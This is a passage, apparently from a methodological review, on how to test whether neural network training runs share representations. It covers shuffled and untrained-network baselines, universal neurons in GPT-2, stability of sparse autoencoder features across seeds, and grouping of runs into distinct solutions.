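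Shuffling can also expose a badly constructed statistic. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (Leutenegger, 2026) used brain data from three people and computed one reliability ceiling by correlating each person's similarity structure with the average of all three. The ceiling was 0.572 with the correct labels and 0.548 when the labels were shuffled independently for each person. Nearly all of it came from including each person's own data in the average. When the average excluded the person being compared, the shuffled value was zero.

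### Inputs that are not interchangeable

The procedure assumes exchangeability, meaning that if the runs were unrelated, the correct pairing of inputs would be statistically no different from a shuffled one. This is reasonable for photographs drawn independently from a large collection, but not for successive words of a document or frames of a film. Activity that changes slowly contains fewer independent observations than time points, so two unrelated slow signals often correlate by chance. Shuffling individual time points removes this slow variation and makes the critical value too low.

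Waehner, Tagliazucchi and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *The Platonic Brain*, with networks trained on EEG, which records electrical activity at the scalp. They slid one network's activity along the recording by a random amount and moved the end back to the start, instead of shuffling it. This circular shift breaks the pairing but keeps each signal's own timing. In one family of EEG networks, neighbour overlap with a vision model rose with network size. This was not good evidence of convergence, because the circular-shift baseline rose at a comparable rate and the excess over it showed no consistent increase.

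For text, a researcher can swap whole documents of equal length, keeping the words within each in order. For images, a researcher can also shuffle photographs only within each class. The shuffled scores then still include any agreement about the classes, so only agreement about individual images within a class counts as above chance. This test is useful for image classifiers like those of Mehrer's group, which agreed mainly on categories.

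### Do larger models converge?

Calibration has changed the debate over the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. It holds that more capable networks represent the world in increasingly similar ways, even if one learned from images and another from text. Gröger and colleagues repeated the original comparison on 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 images with captions and the best score over all layer pairs. Calibration reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85.

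They concluded that the apparent global convergence largely disappears, but that networks do converge on which inputs are close neighbours. Although the trend with capability mostly disappeared, all 204 pairs still showed above-chance agreement on both kinds of measure.

In September 2026, You, Jang and colleagues argued in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that this comparison mixed up two differences, because neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, whereas CKA is global and depends on them. They proposed a global measure that ignores exact distances. It links all the inputs into a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total length that connects every input, and counts the links that two networks share. After calibration, this overlap also generally rose with model size. The trend flattened for both neighbours and trees when linked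 inputs also had to lie at similar distances in the two networks. The researchers concluded that networks converge on which inputs are related, both locally and globally, but much less on how far apart they are.

The spanning tree is weaker evidence of global structure than it seems, because it always links each input to its nearest neighbour. Shi and colleagues found that these nearest-neighbour links made up about 88% of the links that vision and language models shared.

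They also found that calibration can remove a trend. Across three sizes of the language model LLaMA-1, the correlation between size and the best CKA went from 0.68 to −0.85 after calibration, because the chance level of the maximum grew faster than the score. With layers fixed in advance and the original preprocessing, the calibrated trend kept its sign in all four model families. Global convergence therefore remains an open question. A study of whether runs agree more as models grow has the same problem, and the simplest way to avoid it is to fix the layers beforehand.

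### Inputs that resemble one another

Two photographs of the sea have similar pixels, so they produce similar activity even in a network with random weights. Suppose neuron j in a layer computes Σ_k w_jk x_k from pixels x_k, where the weights are independent and random with mean 0 and variance σ². The product of a neuron's responses to images x and y then has an expected value of σ² times the inner product of the images. In a layer with many neurons, the average over neurons is close to this value for every pair of images, so the layer's similarity matrix is nearly proportional to that of the pixels. A second random network has nearly the same matrix, although neither network has been trained.

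Shuffling can't correct for this. It breaks the pairing between the two networks' responses to each photograph, so the shuffled scores contain none of the agreement that the photographs cause. That agreement remains in the observed score and counts as above chance. Calibrated CKA stayed at zero when Gröger's group gave unrelated random networks the same inputs, but those inputs were independent Gaussian noise, which has no groups of similar items for the networks to reproduce.

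In *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) demonstrated the problem with 20 small photographs and the first layer of a ResNet-18 classifier. They made two random networks by adding large noise to every weight of a trained one. The random pair had a CKA of 0.99, while a trained network and its fine-tuned copy, which should have had far more in common, had a CKA of only 0.95. Correcting for the similarity of the images lowered the scores to 0.43 for the random pair and 0.72 for the trained pair. With only 20 images, dimension may have inflated all four scores, so the fall from 0.99 to 0.43 does not isolate the effect of the inputs.

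#### The regression correction

Cui and colleagues treat a network's similarity matrix K as a multiple of the input similarity matrix K₀ plus a remainder:

K = αK₀ + R

Least squares gives α, the sum of the products of corresponding entries in K and K₀ divided by the sum of the squared entries of K₀. The researcher subtracts αK₀ from each network's matrix and compares the remainders. CKA requires one more step, because a remainder may no longer be a valid matrix of inner products. Cui's group removed the remainder's negative eigenvalues and rescaled the rest.

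The correction assumes that input similarity has a linear effect and that everything else adds to it. Suppose three pairs of images have input similarities of 0, 0.5 and 1, and two random networks square these values, giving 0, 0.25 and 1. The fitted α is 0.9, and the remainders are 0, −0.2 and 0.1 in both networks. The corrected matrices match perfectly, even though each network's similarities depend only on the inputs. Replacing the similarities with their ranks before the regression, as Leutenegger did with pixel similarity, solves this particular problem because squaring these values does not change their order.

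Cui and colleagues checked the linear assumption by adding higher powers of input similarity to the regression, which barely improved the fit in one trained network. Still, the correction helped mainly in early layers. In one test, they compared each of 50 classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 with one trained on ImageNet, and counted how many pairs scored higher than random networks. In the fourth of eight blocks of layers, all 50 pairs did with corrected CKA, while none or 28% did with ordinary CKA, depending on how they made the random networks. In the last two blocks, no pairs did with either version. Regressing out the previous layer instead of the input helped in deep blocks, but it also discards whatever the previous layers had learned.

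#### Does the correction remove real input-driven activity?

An estimate of the shared fraction should not correct for input similarity, because a response that follows pixel similarity in every run belongs to the shared component. If every run copied its input into a hidden layer, all of the activity would be shared, but the correction would leave nothing to compare.

The correction can also remove things that the networks learned. Suppose the similarity matrices of two trained runs correlate at 0.8 with each other and at 0.6 with the pixel matrix. Removing the pixel matrix from both leaves a correlation of (0.8 − 0.36)/(1 − 0.36), or 0.69. If the runs' matrices correlated at only 0.2 with the pixel matrix before training, most of their resemblance to it arose during training, perhaps because colour helps to distinguish the classes, but the correction removes it anyway. A regression on the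 trained networks alone cannot separate resemblance that training produced from resemblance that existed before it.

The corrected score suits the narrower question of whether runs agree on anything beyond a chosen measure of input similarity. Researchers have to state which measure they chose, because removing pixel similarity, for example, leaves in any agreement that comes from edges or textures.

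### Untrained networks as a control

Untrained networks show how much agreement the architecture and inputs produce without learning. The best control for a set of runs is the same set at initialization, with the same inputs, layers and analysis. *Reason to Play* (2026), a comparison of language models with brain activity during video games, added this control because untrained networks can predict brain activity nearly as well as trained ones. A trained network may therefore easily beat a shuffled baseline even if training contributed little. In this study, however, the trained models scored 6.4 to 6.9 times as high as untrained copies.

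Training can replace a network's initial structure instead of adding to it, so subtracting the untrained score from the trained one does not give the learned part of the agreement. In *To Align or Not To Align*, untrained vision networks shared about 83% of each image's nearest neighbours with each other, but only 9% to 28% with pretrained networks. Most of the neighbours that the untrained networks shared were gone after training. If trained networks also shared 83% with each other, the difference would be zero, even though most of their shared neighbours would be new.

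The untrained score can even be higher than the trained one. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) compared the middle layers of two language models, Qwen2 and FLAN-T5. The untrained versions scored as more similar than the trained ones on both CKA and Procrustes. Such a result may mean that training makes networks diverge from a similar starting point, but it can also come from the similarity measure.

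Whether an untrained network outperforms a trained one can depend on how similarity is measured. Leutenegger's first paper reported that an untrained network matched human primary visual cortex better than a trained one, with scores of 0.053 and 0.022. In a follow-up, *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1 depends on a normalisation*, Leutenegger varied the analysis in 28 ways. The untrained network was clearly ahead in five, clearly behind in nine, and neither clearly ahead nor behind in the other 14. In a second data set with its standard normalisation, it was never clearly ahead. The original advantage depended on differences in average response between neurons and between voxels, which affect correlation distance. Removing the average voxel response within the scanning session cut the advantage from 0.030 to 0.005. Comparisons of trained and untrained runs should therefore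 subtract each neuron's mean over the inputs and, ideally, check the result with a second distance measure.

Agreement among untrained networks can be meaningful. In Mahner and colleagues' comparison of 162 models, dimensions that recurred across more untrained networks still tended to predict people's odd-one-out judgments more accurately, with a correlation of 0.67.

### Matching the null to the question

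Each of these baselines rules out a different explanation for agreement between runs. The table also includes a random rotation of one run's activity. This rotation leaves the run's similarity matrix unchanged, so it tests only whether individual neurons correspond.

| Null | Question it answers | What it cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled inputs | Do the runs agree more than unrelated activity of the same dimension would, after the same search? | Agreement due to similar inputs or a common architecture |
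| Random rotation | Do individual neurons match, beyond the match between whole layers? | Agreement between layers that arises without training |
| Untrained networks | Would the architecture and inputs produce this much agreement without training? | That equal scores before and after training reflect different structure |
| Input similarity removed | Do the runs agree on anything beyond the chosen measure of input similarity? | Nonlinear effects of the inputs, and similarity that the measure misses |

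## Comparing individual neurons and learned features

A high similarity score for a whole layer doesn't show which of its neurons recur in other runs. To label a single neuron as shared or run-specific, researchers search another run for a neuron that is active on the same inputs, then check whether the match is better than the search would find by chance. A similar approach works for the features that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns, but the SAE's own random seed adds variation unrelated to the model.

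### Excess correlation

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, used a procedure with four steps:

1. Feed the same text to every run and record each neuron's activation at each token.
2. Correlate a neuron in run A with every neuron in run B, and keep the highest correlation.
3. Replace the neurons in each layer of run B with random mixtures of that layer's neurons, which is close to rotating the layer at random, and find the highest correlation again.
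4. Subtract the second number from the first, and average the difference over all the other runs.

The result for neuron i is its excess correlation:

ϱ_i = average over runs m of [max_j ρ(i, j) − max_j′ ρ(i, j′)]

Here ρ is a correlation, j ranges over the neurons of run m, and j′ ranges over the random mixtures. If a neuron's best matches in four other runs average 0.80, and its best matches after mixing average 0.20, its excess correlation is 0.60.

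Mixing preserves the information in a layer but combines its individual neurons. A high excess correlation therefore means that a neuron matches one particular neuron in the other run, rather than a signal spread over many neurons.

Chance explains little of the baseline in step 3. With 98,304 candidate neurons and 100 million independent tokens, the best chance correlation would be about 0.0005. Real tokens are not independent, but the baseline mainly reflects activity that is widespread in the other layer. If many neurons in run B become more active at the start of a document, so will many random mixtures of them. A neuron in run A that responds to document starts then has a good match both before and after mixing.

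Subtracting the baseline also limits the measure. A neuron with a perfect match of 1.0 and a baseline of 0.6 has an excess correlation of only 0.4. A low excess correlation therefore doesn't prove that a neuron is run-specific, because its signal may be common in the other run.

### One-to-one assignment and best match

Best matching lets several neurons in run A have the same partner in run B. One-to-one assignment gives every neuron its own partner and maximises the total correlation. If two neurons in run A respond to faces but only one in run B does, best matching can pair both with that neuron, whereas one-to-one assignment has to pair at least one of them with a neuron that doesn't respond to faces.

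| | B1 (faces) | B2 (grass) |
|---|---|---|
| A1 (faces) | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| A2 (faces) | 0.85 | 0.20 |

With best matching, A1 and A2 both pair with B1, so both look shared. The best one-to-one assignment pairs A1 with B1 and A2 with B2, for a total correlation of 1.10. A2 now looks run-specific because its correlation with B2 is only 0.20. Best matching is suited to testing whether a response recurs anywhere in the other run, while one-to-one assignment also tests whether both runs have the same number of neurons with that response. Best matching depends on the direction of the search. Here, all of run A's neurons have a counterpart in run B, but only half of run B's neurons have one in run A.

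*Convergent Learning* (2015) tried both methods on four image classifiers that differed in their initial weights, correlating units in the same layer over the ImageNet validation images. Where the methods disagreed, the one-to-one partner was often a much worse match. The paper suggested that one network might use six filters to represent faces and another only five, which would leave one filter with an almost unrelated partner.

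In the first layer, best-match correlations ranged from nearly 1 down to about 0.3, so only some units had a near copy in the other network. Average agreement was lowest in the fourth layer. Seven of the eight best first-layer pairs stayed the same under mutual information, which also detects nonlinear relations.

### Universal neurons in GPT-2

Gurnee's group studied five runs each of GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium, using 100 million tokens of text. They call a neuron universal if its excess correlation is above 0.5, though they note that the cutoff is arbitrary. In one GPT-2 medium run, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) were universal. The share was 1.26% in Pythia-160M and 4.16% in GPT-2 small. They suggest that larger models may have fewer universal neurons. But Pythia-160M is close to GPT-2 small in size, so size can't be the whole explanation.

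A neuron that matched well in one run usually matched well in the others. The difference between a neuron's best correlation in the most similar run and in the least similar run averaged 0.05 across all neurons and 0.11 across universal neurons. Best matches also tended to be at similar depths, even though the search covered every layer.

Universal neurons are usually inactive but occasionally respond very strongly, whereas the inputs to most other neurons follow a roughly bell-shaped distribution. Many universal neurons respond to something recognisable, such as a particular word, a comma just before the current token, or medical text. For 18 of the 26 letters, the researchers found a universal neuron that responds mainly to that letter. Universal neurons often have near-duplicates within the same run, including 105 that respond to the marker at the start of a text. Matching neurons one-to-one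 between runs would therefore undercount universal neurons if the runs had different numbers of duplicates.

*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) repeats the procedure on five GPT-2 small runs at three points in training, but it labels neurons separately for each pair of runs. This can change which neurons count as universal. For example, a neuron with an excess correlation of 0.9 in two runs and 0.2 in two others averages 0.55, so it passes the 2024 test even though two of those four runs have no close match for it.

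### Why so few neurons match

Runs can agree closely after rotation even if none of their neurons match. Suppose a layer has 512 uncorrelated neurons of equal variance, and run B's activity is run A's activity after a random rotation. A fitted rotation then explains all of the variance. But each run A neuron's signal is spread over all 512 neurons in run B, so its best match has a correlation of only about 0.13. Applying another random rotation to run B doesn't change this correlation on average, so the excess correlation is about zero for every neuron, and none count as shared.

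Real networks lie between this case and a perfect match of neurons. In the classifiers in *Convergent Learning*, some individual units matched across networks. There were also groups of units that spanned the same low-dimensional space in different networks, even though the individual units differed.

The language-model results also come from different parts of the network. Gurnee's group measured neurons inside feedforward layers, where each neuron has its own nonlinearity. McCann's evidence for rotations comes from the residual stream, where no nonlinearity acts on individual coordinates, so the rest of the network can more easily compensate for a rotation.

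### When linear agreement forces neurons to match

*Contravariance Theory* proves that nonlinearities can remove this freedom. Under certain conditions, runs that agree up to a linear map must also agree neuron by neuron. The argument is easiest to follow for the ReLU, a common nonlinearity that leaves positive values unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Its output bends where its input crosses zero.

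Suppose two neurons in run A have values z₁ and z₂ before the ReLU, and two neurons in run B have values z₁ + z₂ and z₁ − z₂. A linear map converts one run's pre-ReLU values exactly into the other's. If z₂ stays at 2 while z₁ rises from −1 to 1, the first neuron's output in run A stays at zero until z₁ reaches 0 and then rises. In run B, the first neuron's output rises in a straight line from 1 to 3, and the second neuron's output stays at zero.

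No weighted sum of run B's outputs bends at z₁ = 0, so if run A's next layer uses that bend, the next layers of the two runs can't be linearly related. For them to be linearly related, run B needs a neuron that crosses zero exactly where z₁ does, and that neuron must be a rescaled copy of z₁.

The theorem has two main conditions:

- The runs agree up to a linear map, plus a constant, in two adjacent layers before the nonlinearity.
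- The neuron is in use, meaning that some inputs push it across zero and the next layer gives its output a nonzero weight.

Every neuron in use then has an exact counterpart, up to scale. In the theory, the share of neurons that must match depends on the difficulty of the task. Let m be the fewest neurons that a network of the same architecture can use in this layer to reach a given loss, and let d be the width of the layer. A fraction of at least m/d of the neurons must match. In a layer of 512 neurons, this guarantees a match for 59% of them if the task needs 300, but only 2% if the task is easy and needs ten.

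A further result, called zippering, starts from agreement at the final layer alone. If the networks are minimal, which roughly means that no layer has redundant neurons, then neurons must also match in earlier layers, one layer at a time. The exceptions occupy zero volume in the space of possible weights, but they could still matter in practice because training does not choose weights uniformly from that space.

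Versions of both theorems allow for approximate agreement, but errors can grow quickly. If the error can double at each step back, the penalty in the zippering bound grows by a factor of 4⁵ (1,024) over five layers. The paper does not calculate these growth factors for real architectures, so the theorems do not yet predict what share of neurons should match in a particular network.

In transformers, the theory covers feedforward neurons and attention heads but not the residual stream. Searching for matching coordinates in the residual stream can therefore fail even when feedforward neurons match. The theory also explains why it matters whether activity is recorded before or after the nonlinearity. In AlexNet-like classifiers, Thobani and colleagues found in 2025 that activity in one run predicted activity in another accurately before each nonlinearity but much less accurately after it.

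The GPT-2 counts are hard to reconcile with *Contravariance Theory*, which suggests that trained networks often need a moderate or high share of the neurons in each layer. At most about 4% of the neurons in these models passed the universality test. One possible reason is that the layers of two GPT-2 runs are too far from linear agreement for the bound to guarantee much. The cutoff of 0.5 may also miss some real matches. The main theorems cover ReLU and softplus, a similar but smooth function, whereas GPT-2 uses GELU. The researchers expect the result to extend to GELU.

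### An SAE has its own seed

An SAE is itself a trained network, so training it twice on the same activity can produce different features. When SAEs from two models are compared, their features can therefore differ because of the models' seeds, the SAEs' seeds, or both.

Paulo and Belrose kept the language model fixed to test how much the learned features depend on the SAE's seed. They trained SAEs with 131,000 features on the same layer of Llama 3 8B, using different seeds, and only 30% of the features were shared. The SAEs received the same data in the same order, so the difference came from their initial weights.

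Each feature has an encoder direction, which determines when it is active, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the reconstruction. Paulo and Belrose computed one-to-one assignments for both kinds of direction. They counted a feature as shared if both assignments paired it with the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Using best matches instead left the proportion of shared features essentially unchanged.

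Even among nine SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, about 35% of one SAE's features appeared in none of the others. Agreement fell when the SAE had more features in total or more active at once, and rose with longer training. Unshared features were harder to describe on average, but many had clear meanings, so a feature with a convincing description may be missing from another SAE. For example, one unshared feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its nearest counterpart in a second SAE was almost unrelated.

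### How often a feature reappears

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured how likely each feature was to reappear in another SAE. They trained 96 SAEs, each with 16,384 features and a different seed, on layer 7 of one GPT-2 model. For each feature in one SAE, they calculated the reappearance probability as the fraction of the other 95 SAEs that had a feature with a decoder cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. The average was about 0.75. About 52% of features were stable, with a probability of at least 0.95, and 10% were unstable, with a probability of at most 0.05.

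Accurately estimating the probability that a feature appears in another SAE requires many SAEs. A feature with a true probability of 0.75 has a 56% chance of appearing in both of two other SAEs, which would make it look perfectly stable, but only a 6% chance of appearing in all of ten others.

Stable features accounted for most of what the SAE reconstructed. Gerasimov and colleagues removed randomly chosen features from the reconstruction and put the result back into GPT-2. Unstable features were active on only 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, so they removed four unstable features for every stable one. By these averages, that removed about 1.6 times as many activations from the unstable group. Removing stable features still did much more damage to the reconstruction and next-token prediction.

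Judging by automatically generated descriptions, unstable features tend to respond to spelling and punctuation, while stable ones more often respond to grammar or meaning. The descriptions mentioned a "substring" for 39% of unstable features and 11% of stable ones, and a "phrase" for 4% of unstable features and 32% of stable ones.

The type of SAE also affects stability. These were TopK SAEs, which keep only the k strongest features for each token. An older type, which penalises total activity, had only 0.3% unstable features at similar sparsity, but it explained 83% of the variance instead of 89%. Longer training reduced the unstable share of the TopK SAEs to about 8%, where it levelled off.

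As a control, Gerasimov's group trained SAEs on a GPT-2 model with random weights. Few features were stable, but some automatic feature descriptions still scored well. Measuring stability can therefore reveal a failure that researchers would miss if they relied on plausible descriptions alone.

### Unstable features in a reproducible subspace

A feature may be unstable because every SAE reconstructs the same activity but divides it into different features. Suppose two SAEs each use ten perpendicular features to cover the same ten-dimensional space, and the two sets differ by a random rotation. Only about 8% of the features in one set would have a match in the other with a cosine of at least 0.7.

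Gerasimov's group found evidence for this in GPT-2. Unstable features had an effective dimension of about 0.59 to 0.65 of the layer's width, compared with 0.80 for stable features. The main directions spanned by one SAE's unstable features captured another SAE's unstable features nearly as well as they captured the first SAE's.

That overlap is weaker evidence than it seems, because two large subspaces of the same layer always overlap considerably. A classifier gives better evidence that the region is specific to unstable features. It was trained to recognise unstable features from their directions in one SAE and worked almost as well on another, with an F1 score of up to about 0.73. F1 combines the share of unstable features found with the share of features labelled unstable that are unstable. Labelling every feature unstable would score at most about 0.18.

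The researchers also reproduced the effect in artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty of the features pointed in unrelated directions, and SAEs trained with different seeds recovered them almost perfectly. The other 20 lay in a single plane, and their reappearance probability was only about 0.25. This shows that crowding features into a small space is enough to make them unstable, though the researchers acknowledge it doesn't prove that every unstable feature in GPT-2 arises this way.

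### Wider SAEs and rare features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, give a different explanation, based on how common each feature is. They trained SAEs on text embeddings from a Google model and compared two seeds at each of three widths, again with a cosine cutoff of 0.7.

| Features in each SAE | Matched between seeds | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 470 | 91.8% |
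| 4,096 | 3,564 | 87.0% |
| 32,768 | 17,856 | 54.5% |

The share of features that are matched falls as SAEs get wider, which agrees with Paulo and Belrose's conclusion that SAEs diverge as they grow. However, the number of matched features rises from 470 to nearly 18,000, so a wide SAE finds many more reproducible features than a narrow one, as well as many more that vary.

Peng's group assumes that the model builds its activity from a fixed set of true features, with only a few active at a time. They prove that a well-trained SAE with room for m features must recover every feature whose frequency exceeds

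C × (the combined frequency of all features beyond the m most common)

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on m. Common features are therefore guaranteed to recur, and rare ones may vary between SAEs. This fits the finding that unstable features in GPT-2 were active less often. But frequency isn't the whole explanation, because Paulo and Belrose found a significant number of unshared features that were active more often than features shared by all nine SAEs.

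The two explanations are compatible. The proof by Peng and colleagues assumes that different small combinations of features produce clearly different activity. Twenty features that lie in one plane violate that assumption, because any three of them are linearly dependent. The theorem then gives no guarantee, no matter how common those features are.

### How cutoffs change the count

A cosine of 0.7 is far above chance but well short of identity. It corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees, and one direction accounts for only 49% of the other's squared length. EleutherAI, Paulo and Belrose's research group, explained the choice of cutoff in a blog post, saying that it excludes more than 99% of features whose encoder and decoder assignments disagree. The cutoff is a sensible rule for finding reliable partners, but meeting it doesn't show that the partners do the same thing.

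In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) directly tested whether matched features from SAEs with different seeds have similar effects on the outputs of two vision models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li removed a feature's contribution from a layer, separately removed its partner's contribution, and compared the resulting changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most 25% of the squared size of the first. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the model, the layer and the width of the SAE. When Li shuffled the partners, none of 4,608 pairs passed.

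Even pairs with encoder and decoder cosines above 0.7 often failed. In layer 6 of DINOv2, 208 of 512 such pairs did. The reason is clear from how much the two contributions differ at the layer itself:

error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here c is the cosine of the decoder directions, ρ is the cosine of the two features' activity over the tokens, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. With c = 0.9, ρ = 0.9 and r = 1, the error is 0.38, above the limit of 0.25. The lowest possible error for a given c and ρ is 1 − c²ρ², so a pair can meet the limit only if cρ is at least 0.87. A pair with a decoder cosine of 0.7 can't meet it, even if both features are active on exactly the same tokens. Li found that applying this limit to the layer error correctly predicted the result of the output test for about 99% of pairs.

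The share that passed also depends on how much error the test allows.

| Model and layer | Error up to 0.1 | Up to 0.25 | Up to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 7.5% | 11.9% | 16.3% |
| DINOv2, layer 11, narrower SAE | 61.1% | 69.9% | 74.9% |

Lowering a cutoff for cosine similarity usually adds matches, but it can reduce the count under exclusive matching, which Peng and colleagues also tried. This rule counts a pair only if neither feature has another partner above the cutoff, and a lower cutoff gives features more eligible partners. Since the matching rules and cutoffs differ, the 30% figure for Llama and the 0.75 average for GPT-2 are not directly comparable. A plot of the matched share against the cutoff is more informative than a single percentage.

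### Measuring the SAE's variation first

Before comparing SAEs from different models, researchers need to measure how much SAEs trained on the same model differ. Suppose two SAEs trained on one run share 42% of their features, and two SAEs trained on different runs share 35% after alignment. Changing the model reduces the share by only 7 percentage points. The 65% of features that fail to match across runs can't all be called run-specific, because 58% fail to match even when the model is the same.

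| Model run | SAE seed | What lowers the match |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Different | Variation of the SAE alone |
| Different | Different | Variation of the SAE and of the model |
| Different | Same | Both, but a common starting point can raise the match |

A comparison between models should use SAEs trained from different seeds. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in its public Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed. They suspect that this explains why another group matched features so well across layers. A shared seed may also explain why McCann found nearly identical feature directions in different language models.

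*How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) shows how easily the baseline can mislead. The researchers counted two features as a match if they were each other's nearest neighbours with a cosine of at least 0.7. Only 1.1% to 3.9% of features matched between SAEs with different seeds on the same language model. When the researchers compared the original model with lightly pruned copies, which had some weights removed, 50% to 80% of features matched. They describe this as 18 to 29 times above the "floor" set by the SAE's own variation.

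However, when SAEs are trained from independent seeds, the match rate between two SAEs for the same model should be close to a ceiling, because a pruned model is unlikely to resemble the original more than the original resembles itself. More likely, the SAEs for the original and pruned models started from the same seed, since the researchers used seed 0 as their reference. The high match rate would then partly reflect the shared starting directions.

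Comparing feature directions between SAEs from different runs also requires common coordinates. Researchers can rotate one SAE's feature directions with the map fitted between the runs. Alternatively, they can correlate the features' activity over the same tokens, which requires no map. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, recommends reporting the stability of features across seeds alongside the reconstruction loss.

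Some conclusions don't depend on individual features. *PhysSAE* (2026) trained three SAEs on each of several networks that solve physics equations. Agreement between those SAEs was low, with an average cosine of about 0.35, but a measure of where features had their effects was still stable across network seeds.

### Training one SAE on several runs

Joint training removes the need to match separate sets of features. In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) trained a single SAE to reconstruct the activity of several vision models from one shared set of features. In 2026, researchers jointly trained SAEs on BERT language models that had been trained with different seeds, after aligning the models' activity.

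A researcher can align the activity from several runs of the same training recipe, train one SAE on all the runs, and measure how much each feature contributes to reconstructing each run. A feature that contributes equally in ten runs may belong to the shared component, and one that contributes in only one run may belong to the run-specific component.

The training objective favours shared features, though. A feature that helps reconstruct ten runs reduces the total error about ten times as much as an equally strong feature in only one. An SAE with limited capacity will therefore tend to omit run-specific features, making the runs look more alike than they are. Comparing the shared SAE's reconstruction error with that of SAEs trained on each run separately can reveal this omission.

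A joint SAE's features depend on its random seed, so they may change when it is retrained with a different one. Training several joint SAEs on the same runs shows which labels stay the same. If a feature counts as shared in one joint SAE but has no counterpart in another, it is not a reliable unit for describing the underlying activity, though that activity may still recur across runs.

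## When runs differ in solution or in internal dynamics

Averaging over runs makes sense if every run contains a shared component plus its own independent deviations. It can mislead if the runs fall into groups that solve the task in different ways, because the average then mixes the groups. It can also mislead with recurrent networks, which feed their activity back into themselves at every time step. Two runs can receive the same input and still differ because each continues from a different internal state.

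### Two groups that look like one population

Suppose five of ten runs carry pattern A over the inputs and the other five carry pattern B. Both patterns have variance 1 and they are uncorrelated, so two runs correlate at 1 if they are in the same group and at 0 otherwise. Ten runs give 20 pairs within groups and 25 pairs between them, so the average cross-run correlation is 20/45, or 0.44. With many runs it approaches 0.5. The variance model would therefore attribute almost half of each run's activity to a component that all runs share, although no such component exists.

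Other averages can't reveal the mistake either. The table compares the two groups with a single population in which every run actually shares 44% of its variance with every other run.

| | Two groups of five | One population, 44% shared |
|---|---|---|
| Average cross-run correlation | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Variance of the mean activity | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| One run against the mean of the others | 0.62 | 0.62 |
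| Individual correlations | 20 pairs at 1, 25 pairs at 0 | All 45 pairs near 0.44 |
| Two largest eigenvalues of the correlation table | 5 and 5 | 5 and 0.56 |

The full table of pairwise correlations does reveal the groups. With the runs sorted by group, it has two blocks of ones on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else. Its eigenvalues add up to ten, the total variance of the ten runs, and each measures how much of that variance lies along one independent pattern. Two groups produce two large eigenvalues, whereas a single shared component produces only one.

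The mean activity in this example is (A + B)/2, which no run computes. If A is 2 and B is −2 for some photograph, the mean is 0. Subtracting the mean from a run in the first group leaves (A − B)/2. All five runs in the group have this same remainder, so it is not specific to any one run, though it could be mistaken for a run-specific component.

Unequal groups are easier to miss. If nine runs carry A and one carries B, the average pairwise correlation is 36/45, or 0.8, which looks like strong agreement. A rare solution may also not appear. If one training run in ten finds it, ten runs have a 35% chance of missing it, and it takes 29 runs to bring that chance below 5%.

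### Finding the groups and estimating within them

The alignment should be fitted to each pair of runs separately, because a common template fitted to all the runs may already blend two solutions. Similarity matrices avoid this problem because they need no alignment. A general linear map can hide the difference between groups of runs that contain the same information at different strengths, so it helps to make the table with a rotation as well.

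A researcher can then cluster the runs, using one minus the correlation as the distance between them. Hierarchical clustering, for example, repeatedly joins the two closest runs or groups. It returns groups for any data, so the result needs a check. The silhouette score compares a run's average distance to its own group, a, with its average distance to the nearest other group, b:

(b − a) / max(a, b)

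The score is 1 for perfect separation and about 0 when runs are no more similar within groups than between them. If runs correlate at 0.9 within groups and 0.1 between them, the score is 0.8/0.9, or 0.89. The baseline is the score that the same procedure gives for simulated runs from one population with the same average correlation. The groups should also reappear on inputs not used in the clustering.

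Even if the groups reappear on new inputs, they may not be separate. If every run mixed A and B in its own proportions, the second eigenvalue would also be large, and the same runs would be close to each other on any inputs. But the correlations would take many intermediate values instead of falling into a high range and a low range, so any division into groups would be arbitrary.

Once the groups are clear, the variance model needs an extra term for run i in group k:

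x_i = s + g_k + u_i

Here s is common to all runs, g_k is common to the runs in group k, and u_i is specific to run i. If the three parts are uncorrelated, the correlation between runs in different groups estimates the share of the variance due to s, and the correlation between runs in the same group estimates the share due to s and g_k together. If these correlations are 0.1 and 0.9, the estimated shares are 10% for s, 80% for g_k, and 10% for u_i.

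Both levels are worth reporting, along with the size of each group. The 10% is what a new run would share with any existing run, and the 90% is what it would share with a run that found the same solution. A group of two provides only one correlation. A single unusual run could be a rare solution or a training failure, and the only way to tell is to train more runs.

### Fixed points in thousands of recurrent networks

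Small recurrent networks are useful for studying different solutions because researchers can often work out how each network performs its task. They commonly look for fixed points, internal states that the network stays in while its input is constant. A fixed point is stable if the network returns to it after a small disturbance, which allows it to hold a memory.

In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) trained 2,880 networks on each of three tasks, using 30 seeds for every combination of four architectures, two activation functions, three sizes and four strengths of regularisation. In one task, the flip-flop, a network receives occasional pulses of +1 or −1 on three channels and must keep reporting the last pulse on each. A typical network had eight stable fixed points, one for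 each combination of remembered signs, and unstable fixed points that routed activity between them.

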